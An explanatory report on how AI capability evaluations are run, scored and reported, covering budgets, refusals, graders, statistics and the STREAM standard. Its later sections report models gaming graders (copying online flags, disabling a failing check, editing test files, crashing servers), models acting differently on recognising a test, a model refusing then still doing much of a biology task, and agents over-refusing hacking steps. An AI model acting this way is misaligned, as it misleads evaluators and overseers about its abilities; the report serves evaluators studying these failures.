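The Standard column shows how well a model plays when it must decide what to write down and then work from its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter column shows how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is more relevant to a customer or someone assessing risk. Any claim that one model beats another on ARC-AGI-3 should specify the setup.

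A description of the system also needs the version and effort level. When Fable 5.2 came out, thezvi compared its 97.7% with "Astra's 98.6%", which was GPT-6 Astra's adapter score at maximum effort. The same model had scored 99.9% at "high", one setting below "xhigh", and its successor scored 100% later that month.

### What a larger budget buys

The effect of more reasoning on scores also varies. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at every effort level with both setups and published the total cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars.

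| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard setup but by only about three with the adapter. An evaluator who had tested only the adapter would have concluded that effort hardly matters. Within the Standard column, scores didn't rise consistently with effort, since the score with no reasoning was twice the score with low effort.

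Maximum reasoning effort was also the cheapest option with either setup, probably because a model that reasons less makes more moves, and each move costs money. Reasoning effort and total budget are therefore separate conditions, and a report should give both.

For agents on long tasks, the total budget can determine the result. NAAIMES refers evaluators to a study of cyber tasks by the UK AI Security Institute, which found higher success rates with larger budgets. A time limit could have changed the result of the institute's December 2026 test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which is the time used in the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's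 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

If the institute had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes out of 12. With a limit of 15.4 hours, it would have recorded about six. All three results would accurately describe the same model, but a reader who saw "0 out of 12" without the time limit would draw the wrong conclusion. Evaluators should report how many failed runs hit a limit, and preferably how the success rate rises with the budget.

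### What the institute disclosed about Zero Energy

The published conditions of the Zero Energy test are unusually informative. The model had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator of the network's research section. It started with network access but no login credentials, and the institute told it the objective without hinting at how to reach it. Unlike the institute's earlier simulated networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

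The table lists the main conditions reported by Help Net Security and in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column is an inference from those conditions, since the institute didn't rerun the test with each one changed in turn.

| Condition | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Higher than with the public versions |
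| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Higher than on a network with active defenders |
| One group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons | Higher, if those protections would have blocked a route |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Higher than on a fully updated network |
| A router error gave access to protected internal services | Higher than for an attacker starting outside |
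| The internet was off | Lower, if outside information would have helped |
| No human guided the agent | Lower than for a skilled person working with the model |

The router error matters most for interpreting the results. The institute intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but the error let them fake connections from inside the network and skip that stage. The institute calls the actual starting point "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do once inside than of whether they could have got in. The next version will test both starting positions.

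Engadget reports that the institute considers the results a minimum for the models' capabilities. This is reasonable for the task the models actually faced, because better scaffolds or larger budgets might improve the results. But the results aren't a minimum for the task the institute had intended, because the models never had to complete the first stage.

A report should also explain every run it excludes. The institute explained that it started 12 runs with GPT-6 Astra, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one short. The model succeeded in all 11 completed runs. Leaving out the unfinished run is fair because the model didn't cause the failure, but it would be unfair to leave out runs in which the agent crashed its own machine.

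### When the model refuses

The institute avoided most problems with refusals by testing without safeguards. Evaluators who can't do that have to decide how to score refused questions. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows how much this decision can matter.

The World Class Biology benchmark has 96 questions on rare expert knowledge. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the time and scored 57.2% after SecureBio excluded those refusals. GPT-5.5's Checkpoint 2 refused 4.9% of the time and scored 53.2%. GPT-5.4 is ahead on these figures, but counting its refusals as zero lowers its score to about 48% (0.84 × 57.2), which is below Checkpoint 2's. Checkpoint 2 would stay ahead even if its 53.2% also excluded refusals, because counting them as zero would lower its score only to about 50.6%.

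Counting refusals as zero measures the help a user would get from this version of the model. Excluding them is meant to measure the model's knowledge, but it assumes the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That assumption is doubtful because models refuse the more dangerous-looking questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

When a model refuses some questions, an evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest scores it could have got by answering them. GPT-5.4 would have scored about 48% if it had got every refused question wrong, and about 64% if it had got them all right. That range is wide but still useful. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, however, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and outscored Checkpoint 2 on the rest. Its range would cover over 90% of the scale, so its score is almost no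 guide to how it would have done on the full test. SecureBio sensibly marks such results with a warning sign in its charts.

Models sometimes refuse a request but still help with it. In SecureBio's tests of agents using biological design software, Checkpoint 2 would decline a request, offer a supposedly safer alternative, and then produce work that met many of the original criteria. On one task, the model scored points even though every run contained a refusal. SecureBio's corrected score excludes all runs with refusals, which left nothing to average for that task. Excluding them makes sense for a clean measure of capability, but it would be a mistake when judging risk, because a malicious user would gladly accept the answer that followed the refusal.

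A report should also say whether refusals came from the model, which can be trained to decline certain requests, or from a separate filter that blocks them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without the biological content filter but with the model's trained refusals in place, so "safeguards off" would have been too vague a description of the test. GPT-5.4's refusal figures included the filter's effect. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse requests once released.

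### When the model recognises the test

A model may also do worse, or just differently, because it recognises that it is being tested. The testing company Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a business, and had read the paper about it. According to Andon Labs' account in thezvi, the model treated supplier failures and customer complaints as tests and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders and gave up bulk discounts, which Andon Labs thinks partly explains its poor result.

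The model's caution only partly explains its final score. It also negotiated badly, paying 40% more for its stock, and struggled with memory, and the score doesn't show how much each problem contributed. The caution might have been a sensible response to a simulation with obvious traps, in which case the score underestimates how well the model would run a real business. But the model might be just as suspicious of real suppliers.

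The problem seems to be growing. In its model report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model puts into words, alongside the results, and to discuss how it might affect their validity. Keyword searches and language models can scan the transcripts for it, provided that people check a sample of what the scanners find. A useful report would go further and include:

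- the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, and how the evaluator searched for such remarks
- what seems to have given the test away, such as a famous benchmark name or an implausible event
- the scores for runs with and without these remarks
- whether the model behaved differently afterwards, for example by giving up early or avoiding risks

A model may mention being tested more often on strange or difficult items, so comparing scores from runs with and without such remarks needs caution. If a model mentions a test in 30 of 100 runs and succeeds in 40% of those, compared with 70% of the others, awareness of the test may have lowered its performance, or the 30 runs may have involved harder tasks. The evaluator could check by removing the suspected clue that revealed the test and running the same items again.

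A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no remarks about being tested doesn't show that the model was unaware. NAAIMES describes measuring this unstated awareness as an open research problem. For now, an evaluator who finds no such remarks should report "no stated awareness in 100 transcripts" rather than "the model was unaware of the test".

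## Scoring, aggregation, uncertainty and baselines

An evaluation run produces answers or transcripts that the evaluator still has to score. Two evaluators who tested the same system in the same way can turn these outputs into different scores, or into the same score with different meanings.

### Criterion, grader and metric

Bug fixes show why evaluators should separate the criterion, the grader and the metric. A reasonable criterion is that the project's maintainers would accept the fix. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, the grader is a set of automated tests, and the metric is the share of problems where the tests pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that maintainers would not merge half of the solutions that pass. If that held for a model that scored 80%, about 40% of its fixes would both pass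 the tests and be acceptable to maintainers. An evaluator who treats passing the tests as the goal, a confusion that Carro and colleagues warn against, will miss this gap.

The same judgements can also produce several metrics. NAAIMES mentions a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are suitable, and the system picks 25 people, 15 of them suitable. Its precision (the share of its picks that are suitable) is 60%, its recall (the share of suitable applicants that it picks) is 75%, and its accuracy (the share of all applicants that it classifies correctly) is 85%. A system that rejected everybody would still have 80% accuracy, but its recall would be zero. A company afraid of missing good candidates should look at recall, while one with little time for interviews should look at precision.

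### Grading by program

The cheapest grader is a program that compares each reply with a stored answer. It always scores the same reply the same way, but it can be too strict. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research results, Kirgis and colleagues report that overly narrow answer ranges led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

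Matching text works especially badly for computer code, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested BLEU, a measure of how closely a text resembles a reference text, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They therefore ran each program against tests, as human developers do, and released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

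HumanEval's seven or eight tests per problem can miss many errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval that has 80 times as many tests and corrects some faulty reference solutions. Almost every model's score fell, by up to 28.9% on one metric. Some of the programs that had passed the original tests were wrong in cases those tests didn't cover.

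NAAIMES points out that deciding to automate grading can also push evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to measure.

### Human and model graders

Long answers usually need a rubric, which lists the marks available and what an answer must contain to earn each one. If the teachers asked for full written solutions to question 41, their rubric might give one mark for using conservation of energy and another for the right speed. Human graders can apply a rubric, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several people for subjective judgements and not telling them what result the researcher expects.

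A language model can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers. It also brings errors of its own, several of which Dubois and colleagues list:

- **Length.** Model graders can give longer answers higher marks.
- **Self-preference.** They sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.
- **Position.** When a grader compares two answers, the order in which they appear can affect the verdict.
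- **Clustering.** On a numerical scale, marks may pile up at particular values, such as the extremes.
- **Invented evidence.** A grader may report something that is not in the answer. Asking it to cite the relevant passage helps.

Occasionally a model grader starts doing the task itself instead of grading it.

A grader's mistakes affect weak and strong models differently even when it favours no model. For example, a grader might accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

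| True share correct | Score from this grader |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 73% | 72% |
| 95% | 91% |

The score for the middle model is nearly right, but only because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The gap between the weakest and strongest models shrinks from 75 points to 64. If h is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, an evaluator can undo the distortion:

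true share = (observed share − f) / (h − f)

For the weakest model, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.20. The correction only works if h and f are the same for every model. Self-preference makes them differ, so the evaluator has to estimate them separately for each model, which takes more human labels.

NAAIMES therefore wants evaluators to check model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Percentage agreement alone can be misleading. If 95% of the answers in the sample are correct, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the humans 95% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa is zero. A useful report would give h, f, the number of answers that people labelled, how the evaluator chose those answers, and how often the people agreed with one another. Dubois and colleagues add that a new grading model needs a new check, because models can respond differently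 to the same rubric.

### One LLaMA model and three MMLU scores

The best-known scoring dispute involved MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that should be easy to grade. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, ran a public leaderboard using the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Users noticed that the MMLU score for LLaMA, then the top model, was much lower than the score in the LLaMA paper.

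Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running eight models through three programs: the code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM package, and the January 2023 version of the harness. All three used the same questions and put five solved examples in the prompt. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
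| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with the harness, and Falcon-40B moved from third place to first. GPT-NeoX-20B, which had scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, gained about seven points.

The three programs defined the model's answer differently. The original code compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written something else. HELM took the text the model generated and required it to be the right letter. The harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, including both the letter and the wording, so the wording of the options affected the result.

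The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Hugging Face did not test the prompts and the scoring methods separately, but the scoring method is the likelier cause of the large gaps, because the original code and HELM also had slightly different prompts and their scores for each of the eight models were within 2.4 points of each other. Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began running the leaderboard again.

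MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone would move a score by only a point or so, and an error bar would not have revealed the problem. The disagreements continued after the repair. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that a Gemini model scored 71.8% in its developer's paper and 65.22% in an outside test, both with five examples. Stanford CRFM complained that many developers still didn't publish enough of their prompts for anyone to repeat their tests.

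### Several attempts at one item

Many evaluators run each item more than once and then have to combine the attempts. A common metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the probability that k attempts drawn at random, without replacement, contain no success. The evaluator calculates this for each item and averages the results.

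With 3 successes in 10 runs, the same formula gives very different results:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 − 7/10 | 30% |
| pass@2 | 1 − 21/45 | 53% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21/252 | 92% |
| Both of two runs succeed | 3/45 | 7% |

All four figures describe the same ten runs. The last is an example of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which Kirgis and colleagues estimate as C(c, k) / C(n, k). Pass^k suits a customer service agent that has to get every booking right. Pass@k makes more sense when a failed attempt has no consequences and someone can recognise a success, as when an attacker tries to break into a server.

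Estimating pass@5 from an observed success rate of 0.3 as 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 83%, uses a method that Chen and colleagues show is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the observed success rate is uncertain and the formula is concave.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues' best model solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% when any of 100 attempts could count. It solved 44.5% when they chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability. A programmer with no tests to run would get a result much closer to 44.5% than to 77.5%. The best temperature can also depend on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help only when one success is enough.

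A single average hides how a model's successes are spread across items and runs. If model R succeeds in 3 of 10 runs on every item, and model S always solves 30% of the items and never solves the others, both have a pass@1 of 30%. R's pass@5 is 92% and S's is 30%, but the chance that two runs on the same item both succeed is 7% for R and 30% for S. Real tests show milder versions of this. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which introduces a publication on statistical models for evaluations, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than on others. When judging whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question.

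### How far off a score could be

Suppose a model gets 83 of 100 items right, and the items are a random sample from a large pool of similar questions. The evaluator wants a range of plausible values for p, the model's success rate on the whole pool. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, keeps every p that would make a result of 83% unsurprising. For a 95% interval, "unsurprising" means within 1.96 standard errors:

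|0.83 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms gives a quadratic:

1.0384p² − 1.6984p + 0.6889 ≤ 0

Its roots are 0.745 and 0.891, so the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. For any observed share p̂, n items and z = 1.96, the endpoints are:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

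The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 76% to 90%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors of this kind, which rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this method. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the familiar formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 84% to 100%.

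Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known success rates. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the familiar formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, which they consider a serious failure. That judgment is fair for tests with 10 or 20 items and for scores near 0% or 100%, but it seems too harsh for a mid-range score on 100 items, where the familiar formula and Wilson's differ by about a percentage point at each end of the interval. Wilson's formula is just as easy to compute and does equally well on large tests, so there is little reason to use the familiar one for a simple pass rate.

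Both formulas assume that the items are independent, and this assumption often matters more than the choice between them. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. In the most extreme case, a model gets either every item in a group right or every item wrong, and the effective sample size is the number of groups. A test with 400 items built from 20 templates could then have a standard error of 11 points at a score of 50%, compared with 2.5 points from the simple formula.

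Repeated attempts at an item are a group too, so ten runs of 100 items do not amount to 1,000 independent results. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variation between items + variation between attempts / K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of attempts at each. More attempts reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1, going from one attempt to four halves the variance. No number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it, so reducing it further requires more items. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between items.

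Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct interval is twice as wide as the published one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for these calculations, adds that the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

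An interval can also be too wide for its purpose. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on all similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy should be narrower because it doesn't have to account for which questions the designers happened to choose. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the better default because most readers of a score want to know about questions beyond the test, but the report should specify which accuracy the error bar is for.

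### When two intervals overlap

Two models take the same 1,000-item test. The first gets 830 right, with a Wilson interval of 80.5% to 85.2%, and the second gets 870, with an interval of 84.8% to 88.9%. The intervals overlap, so many readers would conclude that the models might be equally good.

That rule is too strict even when we have only the two totals. The uncertainty in a difference is smaller than the sum of the two uncertainties, because the two scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.83 × 0.17/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/1,000), or 1.6 points, which gives an interval of 0.9 to 7.1 points for the second model's lead and so excludes zero.

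The results for individual items say much more.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 810 | 20 |
| **First model wrong** | 60 | 110 |

The models had the same result on 920 items, so those items don't favour either one. The second model won 60 of the other 80. If the models were equally good, each of those 80 items would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen less than once in 100,000 times. This calculation is McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results.

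The paired calculation also narrows the interval for the difference. Each item scores +1 if only the second model solved it, −1 if only the first did, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.04 and the standard error is √((0.08 − 0.04²)/1,000), or 0.9 points, which gives an interval of 2.3 to 5.7 points for the lead. Miller calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it needs no further runs. The interval narrows because the same items tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting the scores cancels out that shared difficulty.

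Someone who has only the two percentages can't do a paired test, so evaluators need to publish or share the result for each item. On small tests, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version of the paired comparison, because the usual paired intervals are too narrow there. Leaderboards need even more caution, because testing all 45 pairs of ten equally good models at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average.

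### Comparing models with people

A score of 10% could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the test is. A human baseline gives readers something to compare it with, if they know who took the test and how. In 2025, Wei and colleagues used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI, including the common claim that a model is "superhuman".

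Much of the difficulty comes from testing small groups of people. Suppose five physics teachers take the science test, and their scores average 80% with a standard deviation of ten points. A 95% interval for physics teachers in general, allowing for the small group, runs from about 68% to 92%. An evaluator who treated their 500 answers as independent would get 76% to 83%, and might announce that a model with 73% was worse than physics teachers, even though five teachers are too few to tell.

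The human baseline also depends on how the evaluator combines people's answers. On OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the expert consensus scored 12 points higher than the median expert, and either score could be reported as "expert performance". Because a consensus draws on several people, a fair comparison would use an answer that several runs of the model agree on. Comparing one attempt by a person with the best of 12 attempts by a model would unfairly favor the model.

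NAAIMES wants baselines to be validated and statistically robust. For readers to use one, it should come with at least the following:

- how many people took part, how the evaluator found them, and what relevant training they had
- which items they answered, and whether the model answered the same ones in the same format
- their time limit, tools, internet access, instructions, practice and pay
- whether the same grader marked people and model by the same rules
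- how the evaluator combined their scores, with an interval that reflects the number of people as well as the number of items

People who are paid the same regardless of effort may stop early on hard items, which would make the human baseline too low.

### Passing without doing the task

A grader can work as designed and still give credit for the wrong thing. This is a particular problem with agents because they can run code and search for files, which gives them many more ways to pass. In 2025, CAISI used language models to search its old transcripts for two kinds of cheating: finding the solution during the test, and what it calls grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic check without completing the task.

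On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got the flag from a solution posted online, and one such case for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already fixed the bug. In another case, o4-mini had to repair a program that stopped when an internal check failed, and it disabled the check. CAISI counted five such o4-mini solutions among 498 tasks.

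Five tasks out of 498 add one percentage point to a score, which matters only in a close comparison. The problem was worse on CVE-Bench, where the agent has to exploit a particular security flaw and the grader checks for an effect such as the server going down. GPT-4o took a server down by sending it an endless stream of random data, which would overwhelm a server with or without the flaw. Several models bypassed the intended flaw, often on the same few tasks. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, so each one was worth almost seven points.

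These counts are minimums because CAISI's search may have missed some cases, as CAISI acknowledges, though people confirmed every successful case it found. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but no guess worked. Models also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the benchmark restores those files before grading. The models in this study are now well behind the best, and more capable agents may succeed at such attempts. GPT-5 found flags online more often than its predecessor, o3.

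### Reading the transcripts

A pass rate doesn't show whether an agent fixed the bug or disabled the check, so the evaluator has to read the transcript, or log, to find out. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of UK AISI and CAISI, divide log analysis into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in the logs, from a keyword search to a language model with a rubric.

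Because nobody can read every transcript, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some at random and choosing others that show signs of a problem. An agent may have taken a shortcut if it succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or if it solved a hard task but fails easy ones. Runs that stopped at a limit or produced many tool errors may point to a fault in the test.

Their main example began with unexpectedly low scores on hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the failures and found that the agents had sometimes declined to continue, calling a step too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed many, because the models worded their refusals in different ways. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On a sample of 400, its category matched the human label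 99% of the time.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the 99% figure. The researcher supplied the human labels alone, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. After checking the results, the team widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again. Because that set had helped to shape the rubric, it was no longer an independent check. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner under validation but attribute the result to Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model the figure describes.

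Cheating is harder to scan for than refusal because it is rarer. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a scanner that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 59 runs, of which about 15% involve cheating. People therefore have to check the flagged runs. CAISI deliberately started with scanners that flagged too many runs, then removed the false alarms. Its scanners improved when they were given the intended solution to each task, and it combined the verdicts of several models to reduce occasional errors. Someone should also read a sample of the unflagged runs. Even if 100 of them contain no cheating, the rate among unflagged runs could still be almost 4%.

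Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent must follow company policy while talking to a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models judge whether the agents were at fault, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a stored answer that contradicted the policy. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task from 20.8% to 40.0%.

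The two averages imply that agents scored five out of five on the faulty tasks only about 1.6% of the time. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails always raises the average, so the 40.0% is reliable only if the manual check correctly separated faulty tasks from hard ones. Zhu and colleagues had already used a do-nothing agent to find the opposite fault in the same benchmark, so the benchmark can inflate some agents' scores and deflate others'.

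The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the company's rules.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using language models to read logs only replaces one grading problem with another. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. Their reply is convincing for visible acts such as downloading a solution, but less so for judgements about an agent's intentions, on which human readers may also disagree.

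Evaluators can block a shortcut once they find it. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits its hacking tests to approved websites and software downloads. It also rewrote its instructions, because some had been vague or had banned reasonable behaviour. In the CVE-Bench prompt, it now tells agents that causing the right effect without using the specified flaw counts as a failure.

The evaluator must still decide what to do with the affected runs. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks but uses a shortcut on ten of those. Counting the ten as passes gives 70%, counting them as failures gives 60%, and dropping them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the instructions clearly banned the shortcut. If they didn't, the evaluator should close the loophole and run those ten tasks again, since the agent may be able to solve some of them properly.

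## What evaluators are asked to report and what they may withhold

When an agent passes some tasks by a shortcut, readers can interpret its score only if the evaluator discloses the shortcuts and explains how it counted them. A reporting standard lists what an evaluator should disclose.

STREAM is one of the most detailed reporting standards, with 28 criteria in six categories. Each criterion has a minimum requirement that earns partial credit, and most have further requirements for full credit. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. They revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

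### The six categories of STREAM

The first three criteria connect a test to a threat. The developer must name the capability that the test measures and describe who might misuse it, how, and what help they would need from a model. The developer must also explain which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. In one of STREAM's sample entries, novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. The third criterion requires a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the sample is typical of the test.

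Nine criteria cover how the evaluator built and scored the test. Three apply to every test: the number of items, the answer format and scoring rule, and the origin of the answer key. Another three apply when people grade open answers, and the last three when a model does. For human graders, the evaluator should report who the graders were, whether the graders knew which answers came from a model, how they settled disagreements, and how often they agreed. For a model grader, the evaluator should report which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's.

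The elicitation category covers the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budgets. A developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how that version's capabilities differ from those of the released model. A developer that tried to bypass the safeguards should report how hard it tried, for example in hours of work.

The developer must report summary statistics for performance, a measure of uncertainty, and the results of any tests under other conditions, such as with different safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases. The maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do harm even if the typical answer is harmless.

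If people took the test, three criteria on baselines cover who they were, how they scored, and the conditions they worked under. If nobody did, the developer must explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. Comparing a model only with other models risks what McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting", in which each new model looks acceptable next to the last one while absolute capability keeps rising.

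The last five criteria concern interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for a whole model report. They cover:

- the conclusions and their effect on the developer's decisions
- the evidence that would have changed those conclusions
- predictions about performance over the next three to six months
- the time that the safety team had to consider the results before release
- any notable uncertainties or disagreements.

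The time before release may look like a minor detail, but some safety teams have had only days or even hours.

No evaluation is subject to all 28 criteria. Nineteen apply to a multiple-choice test with no human baseline, and 23 apply to an open-ended test with a model grader and a human baseline.

### One result reported twice

To grade a model report, a reviewer gives each criterion 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Only information in the model report counts, so the developer gets no credit for a human baseline published in a benchmark's paper unless the model report repeats it.

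Suppose a developer tests an invented Model K on 80 short-answer questions about failed laboratory experiments. A bad report might consist of two sentences:

> We tested Model K on an expert-level biology benchmark. It scored 61%, which is below expert performance, so we consider the risk of biological misuse low.

The table grades this report on ten of STREAM's criteria, next to a much better report of the same run.

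| Criterion | Bad report | Entry in the better report | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 0 | All 80 questions | 1 |
| Answer format and scoring | 0 | Short answers, marked right or wrong as the test's designers recommend | 1 |
| Check on the model grader | 0 | Two microbiologists with PhDs marked 40 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.82 against the grader | 1 |
| Model version | 0 | The released version, with its content filter off | 1 |
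| Elicitation | 0 | High reasoning effort, no tools, prompt in an appendix | 0.5 |
| Summary statistic | 0.5 | 49 of 80 correct (61%), a plain average because all the questions matter equally | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 95% interval of 50% to 71%, from one run | 1 |
| People tested | 0 | 12 microbiologists with PhDs, recruited from three universities | 1 |
| Human scores | 0 | Average of 66%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 74%, on the same questions with the same grader; averaged to match the model's score | 1 |
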